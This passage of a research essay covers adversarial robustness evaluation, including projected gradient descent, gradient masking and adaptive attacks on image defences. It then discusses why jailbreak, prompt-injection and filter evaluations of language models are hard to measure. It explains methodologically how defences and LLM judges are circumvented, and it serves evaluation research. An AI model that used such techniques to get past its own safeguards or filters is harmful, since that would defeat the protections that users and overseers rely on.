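Many papers have no use for an adversarial test, so a low share would not in itself be a problem. For example, one sentence that Birhane and colleagues annotated reports the theoretical result that gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, can reduce the training loss of a sufficiently large network to zero. An adversarial test would add nothing here, because a mathematical proof already covers every case that meets its conditions, including the worst one.

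Another sentence from the same list says that the best models for generating fake news are also the best at detecting it, and calls this an opportunity for defence. This claim does involve an opponent. Someone who wants to spread generated articles can reword them or switch to a different generator until the detector misses them. A detection rate for articles that nobody tried to disguise is thus a poor guide to how well the defence would work. (The annotators labelled this sentence as applying to the real world, and gave it neither the robustness nor the security label.)

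The share should therefore be calculated only among papers whose claims a hostile user could defeat. Suppose 120 papers in a sample of 400 make such claims, and 20 of those include an adversarial test, while none of the other 280 do. The share is then 5% of all papers but 17% of the papers that need a test.

Deciding which papers belong in the 120 is harder. A rule based on the use that authors state for their work would leave out most of the literature, because authors often don't state one. Of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read, 68 never mention a societal need, and another 17 mention one without explaining how the work would meet it. Only two mention any possible negative consequence. Researchers who built a malware detector could also avoid the requirement by describing their work as a contribution to sequence classification.

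It seems better to go by the task. A malware detector has opponents whether or not the paper mentions them. So does an agent that reads a user's email, because anyone can send that user a message with hidden instructions. A model that suggests drug doses from hospital records is harder to classify. Few outsiders can change those records, but a badly wrong dose could kill someone. Carlini and colleagues accept that the worst case can matter enough to justify adversarial testing even without an attacker. People classifying papers will reasonably disagree about such cases, so a good study would report the share with and without them.

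Papers on general methods are the largest group in dispute. An author might propose a new way to train image classifiers and show that it is more accurate on standard data. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations that compare learning algorithms from evaluations that predict how a model will perform in a particular application. The author can say, with some justification, that this paper only compares algorithms. The new method is more accurate whether or not either method withstands an attack. The right threat model also depends on the application, because a classifier that sorts holiday photographs and one that checks passports face different attackers.

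The reply is that other people will use the method and tend to copy its evaluation. Hutchinson and colleagues wrote their study because of this risk, and they warn developers not to rely on research norms when evaluating a model for an application. The risk is a good reason to test the passport checker before anyone installs it, but a weaker reason to require the inventor of the training method to guess at every future use. General methods are better left out of the main denominator unless their authors claim reliability or safety, because an adversary could defeat such a claim. An inventor who expects people to train on data from the open web also has reason to test what happens when someone tampers with that data.

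### How to count them

A field-wide count would start with a random sample of the papers that the main conferences accepted in a given year. The necessary size depends on the share, p, and on how precise the answer has to be. For a sample of n papers, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

With 400 papers and a share of 5%, the formula gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points either way. It is a little crude for small shares, and a more careful calculation gives a range from 3.3% to 7.6%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,800 papers. Hutchinson and colleagues read 200, and the earlier reviews of evaluation practice that they cite covered between 60 and 144. A sample of 400 would therefore be large for this kind of work but not unreasonable. Two people spending 20 minutes each on every paper would need about 270 hours in total.

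If the survey is meant to measure papers that need a test, it needs a larger sample. Only 120 of the 400 papers in the example above needed one, so the margin of error for their 17% is nearly seven percentage points. It would be better to screen about 1,330 titles and abstracts to find 400 papers that need a test, and then read only those in full.

The two readers should decide whether a paper needs an adversarial test before they look at its experiments. Otherwise they may find the need more obvious in papers that contain a test, which would artificially raise the share. They should then search the whole paper, including the appendices, and record whether it reports a test, whether it states a threat model, what access the attacker had to the model, and whether the attack was redesigned to suit the system. A reader can find all of this without running code. These details don't prove that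 a test was strong, but they would at least distinguish a serious attempt to break the system from an afternoon spent running a published list of prompts.

Both readers should work independently, at least on part of the sample, so that others can see how far the results depend on one person's judgment. Simple agreement is a misleading measure when the property is rare. If two people each say "yes" to 5% of papers at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

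kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two readers agree on 95% of papers, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, which is only moderate. Similarly, Birhane and colleagues' annotators agreed 87% of the time on the values in sentences, but a related statistic that corrects for chance was 0.45 for values per paper. Recognising a table of results under attack should be easier than deciding whether a sentence promotes simplicity, but deciding which papers need a test will probably be as hard as judging those sentences.

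A language model could do part of the reading. Jiang and colleagues found that their word lists beat language models on at least five of the ten values, but the models that they tried date from early 2025 at the latest, and current ones should do better. The safest arrangement is to let the model sort the papers and have people check samples of both piles. Suppose it reads 4,000 papers and flags 300 as containing an adversarial test. People then read 200 of the flagged papers, of which 60% really contain one, and 200 of the others, of which 1% do. The estimated share is

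(300 × 0.60 + 3,700 × 0.01) / 4,000 = 5.4%

The margin of error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points if people had read the same number of papers, 400, chosen at random. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 3,700 papers that the model did not flag, because a small change in their 1% rate makes a large difference to the total. Reading more of those papers would be the best use of any extra time.

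## How an adversarial test is carried out and where it fails

It is easy to see whether a paper reports an attack on its own system, but judging whether the attack was done well takes some knowledge of the procedure, because a small mistake at almost any step makes a system look more robust than it is. Most of the steps can be illustrated with a CIFAR-10 classifier whose author tries to protect it by compressing every picture as a JPEG before classifying it, hoping that compression will remove an attacker's small changes. Das and others published a defence of this kind in 2018, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) traced the flaws in its evaluation.

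### The limits and the objective

The author first defines the threat model. In this example, the attacker wants any wrong label, may shift each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, and knows everything about the system, including the JPEG step. Beginners often assume instead that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, so they attack the undefended classifier and test the defended one on the resulting pictures. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by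 comparing the model's actual output with the expected one.

Another mistake is to use an attack built for a different limit on changes to the picture. Some attacks keep the total change small but ignore how far any single pixel moves, so they are poor at exploiting a per-pixel limit. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed this mistake in a paper on a defence called k-winners-take-all. The defence's accuracy should have been much higher under the unsuitable attacks than under the suitable ones, but the two were often within a few percentage points, which made it hard to tell how robust the defence was.

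Next, the author needs an objective for the search. The attacker wants a wrong label, but most tiny changes to the input leave the label unchanged, so it can't guide a gradual search. Researchers therefore maximise a loss that changes smoothly, usually the cross-entropy, −log p, which rises as p, the probability the model assigns to the right class, falls.

This works for an ordinary classifier but can fail when the defence also rejects suspicious inputs. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied adds noise to a picture and rejects it if the class scores shift in an unusual way. An attack that maximises cross-entropy makes the model extremely confident in a wrong class, and the detector picks up that extreme confidence, so even a perfect search would produce pictures that the system rejects. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because a higher value doesn't mean a better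 attack. They instead looked for changed pictures whose class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of them. An author who uses an inconsistent loss will typically see the loss climb steadily while the success rate stays flat.

### Projected gradient descent

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If an attack can change each number by up to eight levels in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed pictures, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all, so most attacks follow the gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Computing it takes a forward pass, which runs the picture through the model, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers to the pixels.

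The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves the picture back to the nearest point in the allowed set. The whole attack is a loop:

1. Start from a random picture in the allowed set.
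2. Compute the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past its limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times, and remember the most damaging picture so far.
6. Restart from another random picture, and keep the best result of all the runs.

Suppose a pixel had the value 100 originally, so that it may lie anywhere from 92 to 108, and the step size is 2. If it has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, step 3 takes it to 109 and step 4 brings it back to 108. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name. It descends on the loss with the sign reversed.)

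Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust this search. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested seven fixed step sizes, for 1,000 steps each, on models trained to resist attack. All seven levelled off at a lower loss than a variant that starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows.

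The most obvious error is stopping the attack too early. Pintor and colleagues mention two defences whose developers had tested them with only 7 and 10 attack steps. A sign of this error is that the loss is still rising when the attack ends. Their software looks for this by checking whether the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement.

Some errors come from the attack libraries that authors download. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most popular libraries returned the last image of a run, even if it failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded. Authors who use these implementations unknowingly discard successful attacks. The same attack can also perform differently across libraries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attack implementations by how close they came to the best results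 any attack had achieved on the same models. Croce and Hein's variant of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

### When the gradient is zero

A gradient-based attack on the JPEG defence would fail even if its code had no bugs, because compression rounds numbers and rounding destroys the gradient. In an image with a single pixel, for example, a small change to the pixel's value usually rounds to the same number, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose which way to change the pixel.

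Suppose the pixel's brightness x is 0.54, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.03, to anything from 0.51 to 0.57. The correct label is "cat". The defence rounds x to the nearest tenth, and the classifier then labels anything below 0.55 "cat" and anything above it "truck". The classifier's probability for "truck" is 0.27 at a rounded value of 0.5 and 0.73 at 0.6.

| Brightness x | After rounding | Loss, −log p(cat) | Label |
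|---|---|---|---|
| 0.540 | 0.5 | 0.31 | cat |
| 0.541 | 0.5 | 0.31 | cat |
| 0.560 | 0.6 | 1.31 | truck |

The loss doesn't change between 0.540 and 0.541, so the gradient at the input is zero. PGD multiplies the step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so if it starts from the original picture, it will still be at 0.54 after 100 steps. Because of this gradient masking, the author records a failed attack even though the model is still vulnerable at 0.56, which is well within the limit and gets the wrong label.

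A random start would help in this example, because a third of the allowed range is on the wrong side. With 3,072 numbers instead of one, the harmful region can be such a small fraction of the allowed set that random guesses almost never land in it.

Rounding is one of several causes of masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also describes defences that behave randomly, so that the gradient from one run is misleading for the next, and defences that amount to extremely deep networks, in which the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. Masking can also happen by accident. If a model is very sure of its answer, the probability of the right class can be so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient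 entries were almost all zero. Dividing the class scores by a constant restored the gradient and lowered the measured accuracy under attack. The division can't have weakened the model, since the same class still scores highest and no label changes.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

To get around steps like rounding, Athalye and colleagues run the defence as it is on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they treat it as if it returned its input unchanged. In the one-pixel example, the classifier's own gradient at 0.5 is positive, because more brightness makes "truck" likelier. The attack therefore increases the brightness, and a single step of 0.02 takes it from 0.54 to 0.56. A compressed photograph is also close to the original, so the approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

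Das and others decided they couldn't attack the JPEG compression step directly because it has no usable gradient, so they attacked the classifier without it. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that attack on a classifier protected by compression and another gradient-hiding layer, accuracy was 74%. It fell to 1% when they used an approximate gradient and a loss that favours confident mistakes.

When a defence is random, the attacker instead averages the gradient over many random draws, so that each step follows the defence's typical behaviour. A common mistake is to copy whichever attack broke an earlier defence and call it adaptive. The noise-based detector's own evaluation averaged over the noise but kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so its attack still produced pictures that the model classified with suspiciously high confidence.

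Often nobody knows in advance how a failing attack needs to be changed. The defense k-winners-take-all keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors had attacked it with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues first raised the number of steps to 400, but the loss jumped around and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then plotted the loss close to an unmodified picture and saw flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes only the stretch on which it is computed, so they guessed that averaging gradients over a wider area would give a useful direction. Their final attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the picture at every step and reduced the defended model's accuracy to almost zero.

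A single script can measure ordinary accuracy for every classifier, but an adversarial attack depends on assumptions about the model, for instance that it has a gradient, that the gradient is stable and that the loss tracks the attack's success. New defences tend to violate one of these assumptions, often without their inventors noticing, and whoever tests the defence has to find out which. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

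Parts of an adversarial evaluation can be automated. Pintor and colleagues' software detects six kinds of failure and suggests a repair for each, but two of the repairs require a new loss function, and the team found no easy way to automate that step. Croce and Hein are more optimistic about standard procedures. They point out that even authors who try to follow good advice get evaluations wrong, and they blame the need to tune attacks by hand. Still, they offer their own AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a definitive one.

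AI agents that write and debug code might eventually take over the investigative work. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that in a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others, the best agent solved 75% of tasks written as exercises but only 13% of those based on real defence code. This account is second-hand, and today's agents may well do better.

### Checking an attack that failed

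When the attack fails, the author has to find out whether the defence worked or the attack was flawed. The guide by Carlini and colleagues, last updated in February 2019, lists checks that would have exposed past mistakes. The table gives the main checks.

| Check | What should happen | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same | The search had not finished |
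| Compare many steps with a single step | Many steps do better | The search gets stuck |
| Allow larger changes | The success rate rises | The attack is faulty |
| Allow any change at all | The attack always succeeds | Gradient masking or a bug |
| Compare with a black-box attack | The white-box attack does better | Gradient masking |
| Try several hundred thousand random changes on about 100 pictures | They reveal nothing that the attack missed | The search is too weak |
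| Remove the defence | The attack succeeds | A bug in the attack |

These checks test whether an attack works. An attack that keeps the best picture it has found can't get weaker with more steps, because a run of 200 steps includes the run of 100. With the libraries that returned the last picture instead, more steps could make it weaker. A larger limit on changes shouldn't make an attack weaker either, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. An attacker who may shift each pixel value by half its range can turn every picture into the same plain grey, on which no classifier can do better than guess. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so if a paper reports 40% under changes of that size, its attack doesn't work.

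Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues begin their checklist with a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every check, and they note that some of the strongest known defences don't meet every recommendation.

The checks also look for signs that an attack is weak, and a weak attack may not show any. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct test, in which the researcher plants a weakness and sees whether the attack finds it. For a given picture, the researcher generates some slightly altered copies well inside the allowed set and others at its edge. The researcher keeps the whole defended network except its last layer, and trains a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates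 them perfectly, the copies at the edge are known to be successful attacks on the new model. The researcher then runs the original attack on this model. If the attack misses the planted weakness, it can't support a claim that the real model has no weakness.

Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about as many tries, to make sure that the planted weakness isn't trivially easy to find. Eleven of the thirteen published evaluations they checked failed the test. Failing does not prove that the defence is bad. They compare a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof, which leaves the theorem unproven but not necessarily false.

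### What to report

Once the attacks work properly, the author counts a picture as safe only if every one of them failed on it. Carlini and colleagues add that authors who report each attack separately can end up claiming that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another, which is useless if one of the attacks is weak. They also warn against large tables of nearly identical attacks, which are less useful than a few different ones, each carefully adapted. For example, PGD and the older basic iterative method differ only in the random start, so adding the second to the first gives a reader almost no new information.

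The paper should also report the model's accuracy without any attack. If the defence can reject inputs, it should give the share of ordinary pictures that the defence rejects, because a system that rejects everything would never mislabel an attacked picture.

Randomised defences complicate the worst-case rule. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested mislabelled unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time because its scores varied from run to run. At an error rate of 5%, an attacker who submits the same picture 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Whether this should count as a successful attack depends on how many tries the threat model allows, and an author who did not set that limit at the start must set it now.

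### What it costs

Measuring ordinary accuracy takes one forward pass per picture. An attack with 100 steps and five restarts takes 500 forward passes and 500 backward passes per picture. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the attack takes 1,500 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. A machine that classifies 1,000 pictures a second can classify the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set in ten seconds, but attacking them takes a little over four hours. The checks add more time. Repeating the attack with twice as many steps, for example, takes another eight hours.

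This is inconvenient but feasible for a small classifier. Adapted attacks can take far more computation. The attack on k-winners-take-all computes 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or 2 million per picture. On the same assumptions, that is equivalent to 6 million predictions and takes 100 minutes per picture.

Researchers can save time by attacking fewer pictures. Pintor and colleagues used 100 for each model, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A sample that small can expose a defence whose accuracy falls from 74% to 1%, but it can't show which of two defences is better if their accuracies are three points apart.

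The researcher's own time is harder to save. Outsiders may have to rebuild a defence before they can attack it. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Researchers who test their own defence can skip that work because they already have the code and the trained model, and they know as well as anyone which parts are likely to be weak.

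### Attacking one's own method

The JPEG defence's author is therefore the person best placed to break it, but would like it to work. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to "completely switch their frame of mind" once the defence is finished, and to try their hardest to show that it doesn't work. An author who shows this may have to give up months of work.

Even honest authors can overestimate how robust a defence is. In most machine learning research a bug lowers the score, so the author looks for it, but a bug in an attack usually raises the defence's score. An author who measures 74% robust accuracy has the result they hoped for and no obvious reason to keep looking for errors, while one who measures 1% will probably check everything twice. Authors are therefore more likely to find mistakes that lower a defence's score than mistakes that raise it.

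Other researchers can repeat the attack without this conflict. Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-tests earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones. Coverage is better than that ratio suggests, because a single re-test can cover a dozen defences. But re-tests usually come after publication, so reviewers may have only the author's own attack as evidence.

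## What language models add: unclear success, closed systems, cost and legal risk

An image classifier is convenient to attack because everyone agrees when its label is wrong, a small limit on pixel changes keeps the right answer the same, and the attack can usually follow a gradient. These conditions hold much less often for chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, first posted in 2025, that adversarial problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate when researchers moved on to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They warn that the field may spend another decade without meaningful progress. Two of the paper's four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, spent years breaking image defences.

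### When an attack counts as a success

Developers train chatbots not to produce harmful text, but harm has no formal definition. Suppose a tester asks for instructions for a dangerous device and gets a page of confident text that is vague and partly wrong. A refusal would count as a failed attack and a working design as a successful one, but this page is somewhere in between. Rando and colleagues point out that even people struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work, unless they are experts.

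Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They add that developers have different aims. Some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer trains its models to avoid this. Models without that training lose points for a design choice, even when no one attacks them.

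Success is easier to define for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. If the attacker wants the agent to send an unauthorised email, the tester can check whether it sent one. But a realistic test needs an agent with working tools, such as a mailbox and a calendar. These are expensive to build, so many researchers simulate them and let a language model judge the outcome.

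Some older problems are also less clearly defined for language models. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. That question had a clear answer when the training data was a small set of labelled photographs, but a language model may be able to recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopaedia articles without having trained on the book. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so researchers often can't check the attacker's answer.

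An evaluator must also measure how a defence affects the model's usefulness. For an image classifier, accuracy on ordinary pictures is enough, but people use chatbots for so many different tasks that no fixed test set covers them all. A defence might leave a model's exam results unchanged but make it refuse a nurse's question about overdoses.

### Attacks without limits and searches that miss

Image tests need a limit on how much an attacker can change a picture, because too large a change can alter the right answer. A chatbot's developer wants it to withhold dangerous instructions whatever the prompt, so every prompt is fair and researchers have no common limit under which to compare results. One team may give the attacker a single message while another allows a long conversation. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies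 harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output without revealing any new weakness.

If a model's parameters are public, an attacker can also retrain it. Some researchers try to build models that stay safe even then. Nobody asked this of image classifiers, since an attacker who can retrain a classifier can teach it to be wrong. According to Rando and colleagues, to test such a model the evaluator has to search a space often 1,000 times larger than the space of inputs, and has many more settings to get wrong.

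Adversarial inputs are harder to search for in text than in images. Projected gradient descent changes each pixel value slightly at every step, but the word "cat" can't be moved 1% of the way towards "dog". A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it is a poor guide to swapping whole words. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting searches as extremely inefficient and close to random. There is also no loss function for harm, so attack programs maximise a stand-in, such as the probability of a reply that sounds compliant. But a model can sound compliant and then write nothing harmful. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between the stand-in and the attack's real goal in tests of image defences.

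People still find failures that these programs miss. Both papers cite 2024 work in which human attackers did better than automated methods. Schwinn and colleagues add that automated attacks typically succeed on considerably less than 100% of requests even against models with no added defence, whereas another team got close to 100% by combining human-written prompts with an automated search. Schwinn's group infers that automated attacks make models look more robust than they are.

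This also removes one of the most useful checks on a failed attack. With images, an evaluator can lift the limit on changes, and any attack that still fails must be faulty. Attacks on chatbots fail even though they have no such limit, so the evaluator has to rely on skilled people. When those people fail, nobody knows whether the model was robust or the people were not inventive enough. The gap between people and attack programs may have narrowed since 2024, because many of these programs use language models to write their prompts, and those models have improved.

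### Four objections

One objection that Rando and colleagues consider is that researchers chose this difficulty by studying real threats instead of artificial problems, such as attacks that allow only small edits to a sentence. That is largely true, but it does not make the results easier to measure.

Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks is simpler than securing a classifier. A classifier must label guacamole correctly and never label a cat as guacamole, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. The reply is that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define which outputs are forbidden and harder to check that the chatbot never produces them.

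Developers might also make failures rare enough by surrounding the model with filters. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but object that they make rigorous outside testing impossible. Schwinn and colleagues are more hopeful, because a chatbot filter can read both the request and the reply, while an image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a detector very little to inspect. They also cite strong experimental results for chatbot filters. Their case for filters is probably the best argument against the claim that the problem has become harder to solve, though both papers also give reasons to distrust strong experimental results.

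Finally, newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful text under attack. This distinction is fair, but it leaves out how long an attack takes. A model that takes a month to break is safer in practice than one that takes an hour, although both fail in the worst case.

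The paper's evidence is six case studies of research areas. They give good reasons why progress is hard to measure, but they are much weaker support for the full title's claim that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", because showing a lack of progress also requires a reliable way to measure it.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a success rate

A chatbot test can produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read. Researchers at first searched them for fixed phrases, but most now use an LLM judge, a second language model that classifies each reply as harmful or harmless. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless.

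Because successful attacks are often rare, such false alarms can make up most of the result. Suppose a judge reports that an attack succeeded in 10% of attempts. It flags 8% of harmless replies by mistake and catches 90% of harmful ones. The correction already used for classifiers that count papers gives

true success rate = (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 2.4%

In 1,000 attempts, about 24 replies would be harmful, and the judge would flag 22 of them. It would also flag 78 of the 976 harmless replies, so more than three-quarters of the reported successes would be mistakes.

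The corrected figure depends heavily on the rate of false alarms:

| Share of harmless replies that the judge flags | True success rate if the judge reports 10% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0% |

Researchers therefore have to measure accurately how often the judge flags harmless replies. If people check 200 harmless replies and find that the judge flagged 16, the estimated rate is 8%, with a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way. The true success rate could then be anything from zero to almost 7%, even before counting the sampling error in the measured 10%.

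A judge's error rates can also change from one model to the next. For example, a defence might make a chatbot answer dangerous requests with harmless generalities instead of refusing. A judge that flags everything except refusals would then make the defence look like a complete failure. Correcting the result with error rates measured on the undefended model would still give the wrong answer.

The judge can also undercount harmful replies when a defence resembles it. Suppose an attack produces 200 harmful replies in 1,000 attempts, and the judge flags 180 of them. If the defender adds a filter that works in much the same way and blocks those 180, the measured success rate falls to 0%, although 20 harmful replies still get through. An attacker who adapted to the filter would get more replies of that kind through, and the measured rate would stay at 0%. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence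 can achieve a nearly perfect score in this way, and that the judge itself may be open to attack.

Schwinn and colleagues, citing other studies, write that judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. If a judge were right 55% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies, every attack would have a measured success rate between 45% and 55%, regardless of its true rate. Many judges are also commercial models that may change over time, so scoring the same replies a year later can give a different result.

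Researchers can have people label a random sample of replies from each model under each attack, and publish the judge's error rates with the results. This only partly solves the problem, because people also disagree about what is harmful and may lack the knowledge to recognise it.

### Zero successes in 300 prompts

A paper may report that a chatbot resisted all 300 prompts on a fixed list. If the chatbot failed on 1% of such prompts, the chance that it would pass 300 in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A failure rate above 1% is thus unlikely. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

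This reasoning treats the prompts as independent random draws from some larger population, but lists of prompts often aren't. If the 300 prompts are ten wordings each of 30 requests, and the model reacts the same way to all ten wordings of a request, there are really only 30 trials and the limit rises to about 10%. A judge that misses one harmful reply in ten also raises the limit, from 1% to 1.1% for 300 independent prompts.

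Even a perfect list and a perfect judge would put a limit on the attack success rate only for prompts like those on the list. An attacker has no reason to use such prompts, and has good reason to avoid them if the list is public and the developer may have trained on it. Even if very few of all possible prompts would succeed, anyone can copy one once someone finds it.

### Closed systems

Many of the most widely used models run on their developers' computers, and outsiders can only send requests and read replies. Suppose one group reports in March that an attack works on 40% of requests to a commercial chatbot, and another group gets 5% in June. The company may have retrained the model or added a filter that recognises this attack, or the second group may have run the attack badly. If the company didn't announce a change and no longer offers the March version, outsiders can't tell which explanation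 is right.

Zou and others showed in 2023 that attacks developed on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Schwinn and colleagues report that some companies updated their models soon afterwards and the attacks stopped working. It is still unclear whether the updates made the models more robust or merely obscured the weakness.

Even a single refusal is hard to interpret. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that it may come from a separate filter, from the model itself, or from the website cutting off the reply. An evaluator who doesn't know which happened can't adapt the attack accordingly. Evaluators of closed systems also can't compare white-box with black-box attacks, a standard way to detect gradient masking. Longpre and colleagues say that rigorous research often requires more detailed outputs, the model from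 before safety training, and a version that doesn't change.

Schwinn and colleagues therefore want university researchers to work mainly on open models. Even relatively small ones, with about seven billion parameters, remain vulnerable, so there is plenty to study. Results on open models are easier to repeat, but two teams running the same attack on the same model can still get different results if they use different software libraries or store the parameters at different precision. For commercial models, Schwinn and colleagues propose giving researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period.

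They also present the case against this advice. Open models may always lag behind commercial ones, and a real attacker has to get past a whole system of filters and monitoring. Studying only the model may miss weaknesses in how the system's parts interact. Researchers often have to choose between a result that others can check and a result about the product that people use. Including both kinds of test would make a better paper but take roughly twice the work.

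### Cost and missing tools

In image research, outsiders eventually exposed many weak evaluations. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 published defences that other teams later broke with adaptive attacks. They doubt the same will happen with language models, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to check other people's defences.

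For a rough estimate of the computing time, suppose an automated attack tries 500 wordings in each of 500 rounds, and one graphics processor can score 150 wordings per second on a fairly small open model. Testing one forbidden request then takes 250,000 trials, or about 28 minutes, and testing 300 requests takes almost six days. A university group can manage that once, but if it has to redesign the attack 20 times, as adaptive testing may require, the runs take nearly four months. The group can save time by experimenting with fewer requests or renting more processors.

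Attacks on training data can cost far more to evaluate. To measure the effect of tampered data properly, a researcher trains one model with it and another without it. Rando and colleagues note that a single training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Few groups outside the big companies could pay for even one such run.

Several teams have re-tested language-model defences despite the cost, so the prediction about outside checks was too pessimistic in one respect. But re-testing a dozen defences in one paper, as Tramèr and colleagues did for images, takes much more money and labour when the defences protect language models.

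Software tools make some of this work easier, but they have done more to help people build models than secure them. At the 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues describe, one participant said that adding a machine learning model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. Standard libraries made it easy to design hundreds of kinds of model, but very few offered much support for common defences. Musser and colleagues recommended public funding for open-source security tools.

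The remark was about defences in products, but tests have had the same lack. In 2025 Schwinn and colleagues still found that researchers mostly copied attack code from earlier papers and adapted it to their own programs, which makes results hard to compare. This must be hardest for authors outside the specialty. Someone with a new method for summarising medical records can measure its accuracy with a few lines of standard code, but may have to assemble an adversarial test by hand.

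### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues think researchers could avoid much of this trouble by asking narrower questions. A typical study collects many kinds of harmful requests, attacks the model with a stand-in objective and then has a judge assess the replies. Each stage adds choices and errors. A researcher could instead test only whether an attack makes the model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general.

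They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. The attacker tries to get the key, and no judge is needed because the key either appears in the reply or doesn't. The researcher also knows that at least one input works, so an attack that finds none has missed it. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly plant a weakness in image classifiers to test attacks on them.

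Success on a simple task, however, may not carry over to real threats. Schwinn and colleagues note that image classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes could still fail after a simple change of colour. Similarly, a language model that never uses slurs may still give dangerous instructions. Schwinn and colleagues present narrow tests as a complement to realistic ones.

Rando and colleagues sensibly propose different standards for papers with different aims. A paper that warns of a real danger can demonstrate it without measuring harm precisely, as long as the danger is clear and immediate, but a paper that claims a scientific advance should use a formally defined problem. They want authors to state which they are attempting, so that readers can judge the work accordingly. By that standard, a paper proposing a new defence would not show much if it reported only a low attack success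 rate from an LLM judge.

### Terms of service and the law

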